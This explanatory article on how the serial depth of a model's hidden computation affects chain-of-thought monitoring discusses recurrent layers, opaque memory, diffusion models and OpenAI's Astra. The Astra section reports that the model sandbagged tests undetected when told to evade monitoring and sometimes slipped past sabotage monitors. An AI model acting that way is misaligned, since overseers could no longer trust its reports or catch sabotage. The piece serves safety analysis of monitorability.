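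A recurrent layer passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so the longest path grows with the length of the text. However, depth is defined by the shallowest equivalent circuit, and a circuit can compute the state updates of Mamba, a recurrent design, in parallel. Redwood therefore finds only a moderate increase in Mamba's depth, even when the software runs it one token at a time.

If a model has opaque memory, where it can store hidden states, read them in a later conversation, process them further and store the result, its chain of hidden computation can continue indefinitely. The chain's length depends on how often the model reads and writes. Readable notes don't extend the hidden chain. Similarly, groups of models can build up longer hidden chains if they exchange hidden states, but not if they exchange ordinary text.

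Text diffusion models draft many tokens at once and revise them over several rounds. Their serial depth depends on what passes from one round to the next. If only tokens pass, the depth is that of a single round. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, also passes on hidden states, so every round adds depth. Redwood suspects that even the token-only versions would be harder to follow than ordinary written reasoning, because the whole text can change at once.

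### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

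OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It takes this as a sign that evading monitors may mostly be possible on tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit the argument by Korbak and colleagues. But its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors, and it is still investigating.

The cause of the decrease is not public. Fortune (2026), following a report by The Information, wrote that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looped layers. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4's depth is not public, so this doesn't give an absolute figure. He also didn't specify whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole text, which can differ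 greatly if loops share a cache.

Redwood considers it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Redwood says it is unclear why Astra is less monitorable, but thinks greater depth may be a major factor.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, is more cautious about the press reports. Looping adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and a looped model can still write out its reasoning. It might need fewer written steps, but so might a larger model without loops.

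The decrease could also have causes unrelated to depth. A model that controls its chain of thought better can leave out a damaging detail without doing more computation in each pass. Astra's higher scores on direct answers suggest that it can do more computation before it writes, but better training could produce the same result without adding layers, as the multiplication experiments showed.

Redwood suggests that companies report the depth of a secret design as a multiple of a public model's depth. OpenAI could then say how deep Astra is relative to a model such as Gemma 3 without publishing Astra's architecture.
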